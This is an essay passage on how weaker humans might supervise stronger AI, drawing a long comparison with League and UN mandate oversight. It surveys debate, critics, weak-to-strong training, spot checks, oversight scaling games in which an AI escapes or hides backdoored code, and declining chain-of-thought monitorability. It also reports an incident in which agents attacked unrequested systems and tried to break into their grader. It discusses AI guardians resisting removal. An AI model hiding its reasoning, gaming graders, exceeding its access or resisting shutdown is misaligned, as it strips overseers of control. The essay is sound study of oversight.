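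The fifth condition, that no stronger party did the compelling, is doubtful. Cuba was smaller and poorer than South Africa, but with Soviet weapons and a much larger force in Angola, it was stronger where the fighting took place. The United States and the Soviet Union, both far stronger than South Africa, arranged the settlement together.

The case meets the weaker grade, because the UN shaped the terms on which South Africa left. Without the UN, South Africa would probably have handed power to the parties that won the election it ran in 1978, and SWAPO would have had to keep fighting or accept a government it had not been able to contest fairly.

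## How weaker supervisors are meant to judge stronger AI systems

South Africa's critics at the United Nations could at least understand what it was doing in South West Africa. South Africa published its laws, and nobody needed special training to see what apartheid meant for the people living under it. People who supervise a more capable AI system may lack this advantage, because they could see all of its work and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

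Work on scalable oversight tries to solve the problem of how weaker supervisors can judge stronger AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two definitions that show the term's meaning has shifted a little. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues wanted to make good use of limited human oversight when training AI models, since supervisors were short of time. By 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues were writing about "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task", which a supervisor might lack the skill to do even with unlimited time.

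### A report that its reader cannot check

Suppose an AI system has written a 600-page report concluding that an old dam is safe. An official with no engineering training has to accept or reject it. The official can see whether the summary matches the chapters, but cannot check the soil mechanics. Hiring an engineer would normally solve the problem, but suppose the system understands dams better than any engineer the official could hire.

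Developers also use judgements like the official's to train AI systems. They commonly train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and the training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that this works very well when people can tell good behaviour from bad. If the official can judge only how convincing a report is, training on the official's ratings will produce more convincing reports, which may be no more accurate.

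Most proposed solutions assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (LLMs are large language models), call this assumption fundamental to supervising strong models with weaker ones. The assumption is less obviously true of a dam report, so the methods try to turn the report into something the official can check.

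In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and the official questions it. The official might ask why the report treats the foundation as solid rock, follow up on the reply, and decide after a fixed number of rounds. An honest consultant would make the report easier to understand, but a dishonest one could keep the official's attention on the strongest chapters. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which people questioned a single consultant and made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

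In *debate*, one model argues that the dam is safe and an opponent argues that it is not, which gives the opponent a reason to look for the report's weakest point. It might object that the figure for the foundation's strength on page 212 comes from samples of the wrong river bank. The first model has to respond, and the two narrow their disagreement until it depends on something the official can check, such as a label on a map. The official then picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that telling the truth would be the best strategy for both debaters.

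The proposal drew on complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a judge with limited computing power could use long enough debates to verify answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe this class is far larger than the set such a judge could solve alone. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training on the weak judge's verdicts is complete. Real debaters may not have learned the best strategy.

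*Decomposition* divides the question into smaller ones, such as how much water a flood could bring, whether the spillway could carry it, and whether the wall would hold if the water reached the top. People answer each part, perhaps with a model's help, and can further divide any part that is still too hard. In a version called iterated amplification, developers train a model on the combined answers, and people then use the improved model to help with harder questions.

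Dividing the work can hide a mistake, for example if two chapters are each internally correct but assume different water levels. Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

*Trained critics* are models that look for faults in other models' work. A critic would give the official a list of suspect passages to examine, so the official would not have to search all 600 pages. According to Zhang and colleagues, model-written critiques help people find flaws they would otherwise miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. The official benefits only if the criticism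 improves at least as fast as the mistakes become harder to find.

*Weak-to-strong training* leaves the official's judgement as it is. The official labels many old reports as sound or unsound, making some mistakes, and developers train a strong model on these labels. The model may already know a lot about dams from its earlier training, so the labels may only need to show it which question to answer. Ideally, it learns to recognise sound reports better than the official can. But it could instead learn to predict what the official would say, and so approve the same confident but unsound reports.

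### Early experiments with debate

Researchers need to know the right answer to measure whether a judge has reached it, so they created artificial gaps between judges and debaters on questions that people had already solved.

Khan and colleagues did this by hiding a text from the judge. The judge had to answer difficult comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a tool marked the quotations that matched the text. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and a limit of 900 words, so neither gave the judge more to read. The consultant argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases.

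| Judge | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time. People who judged debates scored almost as well as readers in an earlier study, who had the full text and got 89 per cent on the harder questions in the same collection.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using another model to choose the one most likely to win over a judge. This made the model judges less accurate in consultancies but more accurate in debates, because in debates it helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. This is some of the best evidence for debate as a way to supervise stronger systems, which will presumably be more persuasive too.

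But the judges lacked only the text, and a verified quotation could often supply what they needed. The official has the whole dam report but can't understand it. Kenton and colleagues also tested this sort of gap by having weaker models judge a stronger one on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and college-level questions with images.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. This was a fairly easy test, since the consultant again argued for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the experimenters had hidden an article from the judge, but on the other tasks it gave a weaker judge little or no advantage. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their judges may have had more practice at answering questions than at following debates, so training might improve the result.

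Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the model had chosen correctly or not. Rewarding the model for convincing such a judge would therefore reinforce its mistakes. In debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice, though slightly more likely to reject a right one. They tested finished models and did not train any through debate.

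### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied weak-to-strong training by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They first trained the small model on correct labels and recorded its accuracy. They then used it to label new examples, with some errors, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could perform without the small model's errors.

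They called their measure of success the performance gap recovered. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula, which in words is:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60 per cent right, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

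The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, a model of GPT-4's size with a teacher at the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of it, but students closer in size to their teachers could recover more than 40 per cent. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent, which is discouraging because developers rely on such predictions to train chatbots.

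Simple changes to the training helped on some tasks. One change rewarded the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. Training in stages, with each model teaching one only somewhat larger than itself, helped in chess but did little for the language questions and nothing for predicting preferences.

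The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved early in training and then got worse as it fitted the faulty labels more closely. The researchers could see when it was best to stop because they had the correct answers. The official has no correct labels for the dam reports, so she could not tell when to stop or calculate how much of the gap a model had recovered.

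Another reason for caution is that the large models had learned from text by people who could do the tasks, so the ability the weak labels brought out was in some sense already there. Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. Future models may also know a great deal about how people judge things, which would make it easier for them to imitate a human supervisor's errors. The researchers presented their methods as a proof of concept and did not recommend using them in practice.

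### The effect of a wider gap

If a supervisor can manage a slightly stronger system, the next question is how quickly this breaks down as the system improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", who supervises, and a "Houdini", who tries to defeat the supervision. They rated both with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the Guard's rating in a game is *d* points below the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is:

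1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. But a model's rating in a game can differ from its general ability. The supervisor may have an advantage in that game, or extra ability may help one side more than the other. Engels and colleagues therefore had many pairs of models play four games and fitted lines relating skill in each game to general ability.

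They used the lines to estimate how well *nested* oversight would work, where people use a model they trust to supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of ten steps worked 95 per cent of the time, all ten would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. The table shows the estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, assuming the best number of steps.

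| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher estimated success rate than the other three games, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time, so the supervisor's real advantage in debate at this gap is less than two percentage points. A random player would almost never win the other three games. The estimated success rates generally fall as the gap grows.

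The games also differed in which side gained more from extra ability. Better models made better judges of debates, but better debaters were no more successful at defeating the judge. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more, because stronger attackers were more likely to write harmful code that worked, though they were no better at hiding it.

We shouldn't read these percentages as forecasts, because the researchers measured single steps and calculated the rest, and they told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be. Surviving a role-played crisis is also very different from containing a real system. Still, the results suggest that a supervisor can't assume a method that works at a small capability gap will work at a large one.

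A supervisor may also have to succeed many times. Engels and colleagues give a formula for cases where a single failure would mean losing control permanently. If the chance of failure were 1 per cent a year, the chance of still being in control would fall to half after about 69 years. At 10 per cent a year, it would fall to half in less than seven years.

### Judges, critics and spot checks in 2026

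More recent experiments have strengthened the case for debate but also complicated it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared the labels that a weaker judge gives a stronger model's answers after a debate, after a consultancy, or from the answer alone, and found that debate helped. This setup is closer to training than the 2024 tests were, because developers would use these labels as rewards.

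*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) took account of what judges believed before the debate, because a judge who already knew the answer would otherwise make the debate look useful. People corrected their judgements, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised the accuracy of the model GPT-5.2 from about 85 to 90 per cent and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85 to 79 per cent, although the drop could more easily have been due to chance than the rise. These results matter for any plan that uses AI judges to make up for a shortage of human ones.

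Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, required less of the supervisor. Their weak model suggested what to reconsider in the strong model's answer, such as a missing condition, and the strong model then revised its work. The weak model did not have to choose the right answer or pick a winner. Similarly, the official might ask whether the dam report accounted for an earthquake, without knowing how to calculate the effect of one.

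On a test of following instructions, the strong model's score rose from 62 to 72 per cent after criticism from the weak model. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the weak model alone solved 40 per cent, yet its criticism helped raise the strong model's score from 72 to 75 per cent, a gain of two problems. On difficult science questions, the strong model's score for a single attempt rose by less than two percentage points.

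Some of the improvement may have come from having a second try, since the criticised model revised its answer and the comparison model did not. The researchers also reused bad critiques, choosing, where possible, ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the instructions test, the strong model with these critiques still produced a correct answer within sixteen attempts 88 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent without criticism. On the science questions, it did very slightly worse with bad critiques than with none.

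Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to behave as if it had received good criticism, and its results improved over successive rounds of training. They kept the critiques that had led to correct answers. That works for mathematics problems with known solutions, but the official would need another way to tell good advice from bad.

Zhang and colleagues' approach doesn't require the supervisor to be good at spotting falsehoods in general. In their example, a model has checked a conference schedule, and the organiser wants to know whether it is really free of conflicts. The organiser repeatedly picks a requirement at random and compares it with the records, rejecting the schedule if any check fails. If one of 100 requirements is broken, each check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it, so the organiser runs enough checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below a chosen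 limit. The limit holds however clever the model is, because the model can't predict which requirement the organiser will pick.

Spot checks sometimes save little work. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single conflict among 100 requirements, the organiser would have to check 95 of them. Spot checks are much more efficient when each one has a good chance of exposing any error. One well-known test for the multiplication of two large matrices (grids of numbers) detects a wrong result at least half the time, so a wrong result has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such tests. Each test takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

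The mathematics also allows for human error. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true one by mistake. A reviewer who carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time would complete five without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time. Smaller checks are worthwhile if they are easier to do reliably, by enough to offset the added chances for error.

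For the dam, the official could compare randomly chosen measurements in the report with the original records. This would limit the risk of widespread fabrication, but not the risk that the engineering argument is wrong. Someone has to supply a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim, and there may be no known way to do that for a judgement as broad as "the dam is safe". The guarantee is also weaker if the checker is another model. In simulations of this, the answers the checker accepted straight away were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

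### What the laboratories do

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production. A laboratory could be using one without saying so, but after eight years of work on debate, the public evidence for it still comes from experiments.

The shortage of time that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 has become severe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume will probably overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

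As a remedy, they propose that independent auditors select a piece of AI research and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, work on it would stop until somebody could. Such an audit would show whether the official had understood the dam report before signing it. It would be less useful if no human could understand the report. The laboratories would also have to agree in advance to obey the auditors.

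### Reasoning that models no longer write out

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This has given supervisors a useful source of information that none of these methods created. If the dam report's author had written "the samples are from the wrong bank, but the client wants a positive result", a person or another model could have caught it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that reading this text detected misbehaviour better than watching only what a model did, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

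Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that the chain of thought can leave out factors that influenced the answer, and it is now becoming less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, uses the word *monitorability* for how well monitors can catch a system that misbehaves. In May 2026, AISI researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that monitorability was likely to decline, drawing on 25 interviews with experts. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

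One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when AISI's testers told them to, though they struggled to do so in very long texts. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

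The reasoning that models do write down can also be hard to use. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that AISI had found Astra's reasoning more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. The testers often did not receive even a summary of it, and in long simulated cyber tasks up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing.

According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that oversight matters more because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

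Debate, critics and spot checks can work without the chain of thought. The official can compare the report with the soil records without knowing how its author reached the conclusion. But these methods test the work a system hands over, and are less likely to reveal why it did the work that way or what it intends to do next. Written reasoning was the easiest place to look for both.

### Better judgements and better training

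If one of these methods works and the official learns in time that the report on the dam is wrong, the official can reject it and have the reservoir lowered. Developers can also use the rejection to train the system to write more accurate reports. According to Kenton and colleagues, the purpose of a scalable oversight protocol is to produce this kind of training signal.

In both cases, somebody else has to be able to act on the judgement. People can lower the reservoir only if they control the gates, and retrain the system only if they control its training. If the system already ran the dam, a correct verdict would leave it in charge, much as a justified petition to Geneva left the governor in office. A better judgement might persuade people to remove the system, and a better training signal might make removal less necessary, but neither gives them the power to remove it. A judge can also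 assess every page of the report correctly without knowing whether the system would accept correction or shutdown, which depends on its corrigibility.

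## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

People who could judge an AI guardian's work but not remove it from power would seem to be in much the same position as the Permanent Mandates Commission. This suggests an argument from history:

1. The League's and the UN's supervisors were weaker than the guardians.
2. They depended on the guardians for information.
3. They had no means of compelling the guardians.
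4. For these reasons, they could not force a guardian to leave.
5. People overseeing an AI guardian would be in the same position.
6. So they could not force an AI guardian to leave either.

Most of the disagreement will probably be about whether people would be in the same position, but the historical claims also need some correction.

### How weak the supervisors were

The supervisors had legal authority over the guardians but less force to carry it out. The General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate, for example, but the UN Council for Namibia could not enter the territory it was supposed to govern. The supervisors were no less intelligent than the guardians, and no less expert, since most of the Commission's members were specialists in colonial administration.

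The supervisors depended on the guardians for information, though less so once the UN accepted direct petitions. This dependence affected what the supervisors decided more than whether the guardians obeyed them. The Commission relied on Britain's assurances when it released Iraq because it could not check them itself. By 1966, however, the Assembly had enough facts to conclude that South Africa had broken its mandate, and better information would not have removed South Africa's army from the territory. Scalable oversight mainly improves what supervisors know and how well they judge it, so it would have helped far more with Iraq than with South West Africa.

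The supervisors had almost no power to compel anyone. They had no troops, but they could sometimes withhold something the guardian wanted, as the Assembly did when France asked it to end the trusteeship over Togoland. Publicity also had some effect. Gallagher notes that petitions rarely won redress but mobilised supporters abroad, and that the attention occasionally changed what a guardian wanted to do as well as what it could do. Such a change could lead a guardian to leave without being forced.

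The fourth statement is too strong. Nauru is probably a counterexample, and the supervisors seldom tried to remove a guardian. The League never told one to leave, so we can't tell from its record what would have happened if it had. The UN did tell South Africa to leave, but the demand alone did not make it go. More accurately, supervisors without force rarely removed a guardian, and they never did so on their own when the guardian thought it had something vital to lose. This supports only a weaker conclusion about AI. People should not count on supervision to let them remove an AI guardian, which is still a good reason to be careful about appointing one.

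### Supervising a system and supervising its maker

How closely people's position would resemble the League's depends partly on what they are supervising. They can check an AI system's answers and actions, or they can check how the company that builds the system trains, tests and uses it. Supervising the company is much more like the League's work, because one group of people is examining a more powerful organisation of people.

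In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same sort of access that its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, listed these evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. The others were compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how far AI could speed up its own development, and a slower pace for the whole industry.

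By then Anthropic had begun to do this voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The League never stationed anyone in a mandated territory, so the nearest equivalent is the three-member UN council in Mogadishu.

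### Four likenesses

Like a mandatory power, an AI company writes the main report on its own conduct. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just under two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The two versions do not contradict each other, but the public one sounded more certain.

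METR noticed the difference because it had read the private version, whereas the Mandates Commission had no right to see a guardian's internal papers. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. This is a sensible compromise if the evidence is dangerous to publish, but it leaves everyone outside the company relying on METR's word.

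The supervised party also often chooses what the supervisor sees. The Commission questioned whichever official the guardian sent. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied in part on the company's own survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, wording and framing, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar complaint about models. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version, shortly before its public release, when the company might already have been using the model internally for some time. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but it can point to a 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems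 that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. The trouble arose much too early in development for a test of the final version to have caught it.

The third likeness is the volume of material. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, gives a simple model of people reviewing changes that AI agents make to a program. Once the agents produce more changes than the reviewers can read, the share of faulty changes the reviewers catch is:

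share caught = chance of spotting a fault in a change they read × (changes they can read ÷ changes made)

If reviewers can read 100 changes a day and spot 80 per cent of the faults in them, they catch 80 per cent of all faults when the agents make 100 changes a day, but only 8 per cent when the agents make 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and Gholinejad is promoting a tool meant to help. The proposed remedy is for people to review the decisions and rules that the changes must follow, while automatic checks compare each change with those decisions and rules. The Trusteeship Council did something similar with its general category of petitions, but it had no automatic check for the individual injustices it had stopped examining.

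Finally, evaluators can criticise a company but not punish it. METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, but was more favourable about the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not have to act on either finding. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR, and METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the people it evaluates.

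Compulsory evaluation would not necessarily solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework under which CAISI, a US government body, would have to test advanced models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the tests were not finished by a deadline.

However, a government could give evaluators real power over companies, and Amodei's legislative proposals would let the government block risky training. No authority had such power over Britain or France in the 1920s. The third statement in the argument therefore need not hold for people who supervise an AI company in a country with a working government. If evaluators there were weak, that would be a political choice that legislators could reverse.

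But supervising the company controls the AI system only while the company itself controls it. If evaluators discovered that a model had stopped obeying the staff, the staff would still have to regain control of it. Supervising only the system would not be enough either, because a perfectly obedient AI guardian would give great power to whoever instructed it.

### Rivals at Geneva and visits to the territories

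Some methods for supervising AI systems also have counterparts in this history. Debate between models is a little like rival powers questioning each other at Geneva. Germany had a strong motive to find fault with Britain's plan to merge Tanganyika with its neighbours, and it gave the supervisors an objection that Britain would not have raised itself.

Rivals are less useful when they share an interest. In 1926 every mandatory power opposed oral hearings for petitioners, though they disagreed about the questionnaire. Two debating models may have more in common than any two empires, since they may be copies of the same system with the same blind spots. They might also cooperate against the judge. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Amodei, the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the program grading them. This does not show that debaters would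 collude, but a judge should not assume that two models are opponents just because they were instructed to be.

Inspecting a model's internal workings is more like sending a visiting mission, because the supervisor looks for itself instead of relying on the guardian's account. Inspectors can look at any part of the model at any time, which no UN mission could do in a territory. But mission members could recognize what they saw, such as a school. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that current methods can pick out individual features inside a large model but do not explain its decisions. Inspectors with complete access to a model may therefore still be unable to tell what it is planning.

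### When supervisors cannot follow the guardian

The most serious difference between the two cases is in how the supervisors are weaker. The League's supervisors had less force than the states they oversaw. People overseeing an AI guardian could also be less intelligent than the guardian, so they might not understand what it showed them.

Rost argues that theories of government have always taken for granted that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To bring out this assumption, Rost assesses institutions on six dimensions:

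- **Legitimacy:** whether defensible principles justify the institution's authority.
- **Accountability:** whether it has to explain itself and face consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** whether people can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** whether people can contest its decisions, so that it cannot interfere with them as it pleases.
- **Subsidiarity:** whether it has power only over matters that lower levels of government cannot handle.
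- **Resilience:** whether everything else keeps working if it fails.

Rost then imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over a limited field such as checking compliance with treaties. People can override it and must periodically renew its mandate, and it is at least trying to do its job. Even under these favourable assumptions, Rost finds failures on four dimensions that better technology alone would not remove. Better institutions might help with two of them, keeping the system within its field and avoiding dependence on a single system. Rost thinks the other two, legitimacy and non-domination, would need new political theory. Accountability and corrigibility depend more on technical progress.

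Rost also distinguishes *opacity* from *incomprehensibility*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The program was opaque because its developer kept the method secret, but people could have understood the method if the developer had revealed it. Supervisors could not understand an incomprehensible system even if they could see everything in it. The mandatory powers were often opaque, but no one at Geneva thought Britain's reasons for staying in Palestine were incomprehensible.

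If supervisors could not understand an AI guardian, different safeguards would also fail together. Rost divides accountability into transparency, having to answer for decisions, and the possibility of sanctions. Some of these can exist without the others. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. The League had hearings and published minutes but no sanctions, and it could still establish that the South African administration had used excessive force against the Bondelswarts. If supervisors could not evaluate a guardian's performance at all, they could not make good use of its records, question it effectively or know when to punish it. They might not even be able to criticize it accurately, as the Commission did with South Africa.

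Rost's conclusion partly follows from how the example is defined, since people would be expected to have trouble supervising a system far more capable than they are. Rost replies that the same framework gives mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely meet its standard for accountability. This shows that the framework is not biased against every powerful institution, but not that an AI guardian's reasons would have to be incomprehensible.

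People can also judge results without following the reasoning behind them. They would notice a famine or a closed border, however clever the explanation. Rost thinks judging a guardian by its record is the most promising way to justify its authority, but warns that a much more capable system could influence the measures people use. It would also be hard to know what would have happened without the guardian. People judging by results would probably notice if an AI guardian governed disastrously, but they might miss one that governed somewhat worse than it could have, or that was quietly making itself impossible to replace.

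Supervisors of a more capable AI might even lack the concepts to describe what was wrong, whereas a Samoan who objected to New Zealand's policy could at least say what the policy was. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines ants that have somehow made humans serve them. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from spearing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. Some ants die each time a spear misses an anteater. The ants have no concept of a farm and could not understand one even if the humans tried to explain it.

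In another of Conitzer's stories, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They can lead a sick ant away from its colony but may not use a fungicide, and many colonies die of a fungus. Restrictions that make a guardian easy to supervise can also prevent it from doing much of the good people wanted from it. Conitzer suspects that many researchers have a smaller gap in mind than the one between humans and ants. If the gap is that small, debate and spot checks have a better chance of working, and the history of the mandates is a better guide.

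### Voters, courts and dependence on the guardian

The colonial guardians also had voters and legislators who could change their policy. New Zealand became more conciliatory in Samoa after its voters elected a Labour government, and a committee of the British parliament helped stop the merger of Tanganyika with its neighbours. These people could use criticism from the League of Nations or the United Nations even when their government ignored it. An AI guardian would have no voters, and it might not care about its reputation or fear a rival.

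Rost makes a related point about the dictators the Roman Republic appointed in emergencies, for at most six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. Rost thinks the system worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans and lived among people who expected him to give up power and could punish him if he didn't. As Rost suggests, several AI systems with different goals might put similar pressure on one another, unless they found it easier to cooperate.

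Another difference is that the League's supervisors did not live under the guardians they supervised. William Rappard could criticise Britain's conduct in Iraq without worrying that Britain would cut off services he relied on. The people supervising an AI guardian would also be its wards. If it ran their hospitals and food supply, they would have to consider what would happen to them if they tried to remove it, whether or not they succeeded.

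People might also keep giving the guardian more power. Rost describes how legislators could see a system do well in one field and give it another, or how it could exceed its mandate in a crisis and receive approval afterwards. The boundaries of its field might also be vague from the start. Nationalist movements such as Nyerere's often did more than the supervisors to end colonial rule. They could draw on resentment of a government imposed by foreigners, and people might resent a guardian less if they had voted for every extension of its power.

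Having the wards supervise their own guardian could be an advantage. The Mandates Commission sided with New Zealand partly because its members shared the mistaken belief that Samoans could not govern themselves, which Samoan supervisors would not have held. But a few officials and company employees, rather than humanity as a whole, would probably supervise an AI guardian, and everyone else might be in much the same position as the petitioners.

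### Testing a guardian before giving it power

People's main advantage over the League is that they can examine an AI system before they entrust anything to it. The League could not do this with the mandatory powers, because the Allies already held the territories, and it had no way to run trials of how a country such as Belgium would govern Rwanda. Developers can run many copies of a system in simulated situations, change one detail at a time, inspect its internals, and retrain it if they dislike what they find.

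Amodei argues that this work has only recently become worthwhile. He says that slowing down in 2023 to study the models of the time would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Current models can, and he believes that an extra year or two to study them before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He runs a company that profits from building such models, but people who want to stop building them could accept this point about testing.

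The history gives some support to acting early. The ten-year limit on Italy's rule in Somaliland was probably the most effective condition the UN ever placed on a guardian, and the General Assembly set it while Italy was still asking for the territory.

Tests can mislead, though, because a model that recognises that someone is testing it might behave well only for that reason. Apollo lists this ability, called *evaluation awareness*, among the reasons outside testers need deeper access. A copy that governs a simulated country also has less to gain from disobedience than a system with real power, and tests on today's models may not predict the behaviour of much stronger ones.

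The comparison with the League's supervisors is therefore much less accurate before people give an AI system power than afterwards. While they still control the computers it runs on, they can retrain it, restrict it or decide not to appoint it. If they hand over that control as well, they will depend on a guardian they may not understand and have fewer ways to pressure it than the League had to pressure Britain.

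## Could people make an AI guardian step down?

Supervisors can be certain that a guardian should go and still be unable to remove it, as the United Nations was for more than two decades in South West Africa. People could make an AI guardian step down only if it accepted dismissal or they had a way to force it out.

The United Nations could not choose South Africa's aims, but developers have some influence over an AI system's aims because they train it. Researchers have therefore tried to design systems that accept dismissal.

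### Accepting correction

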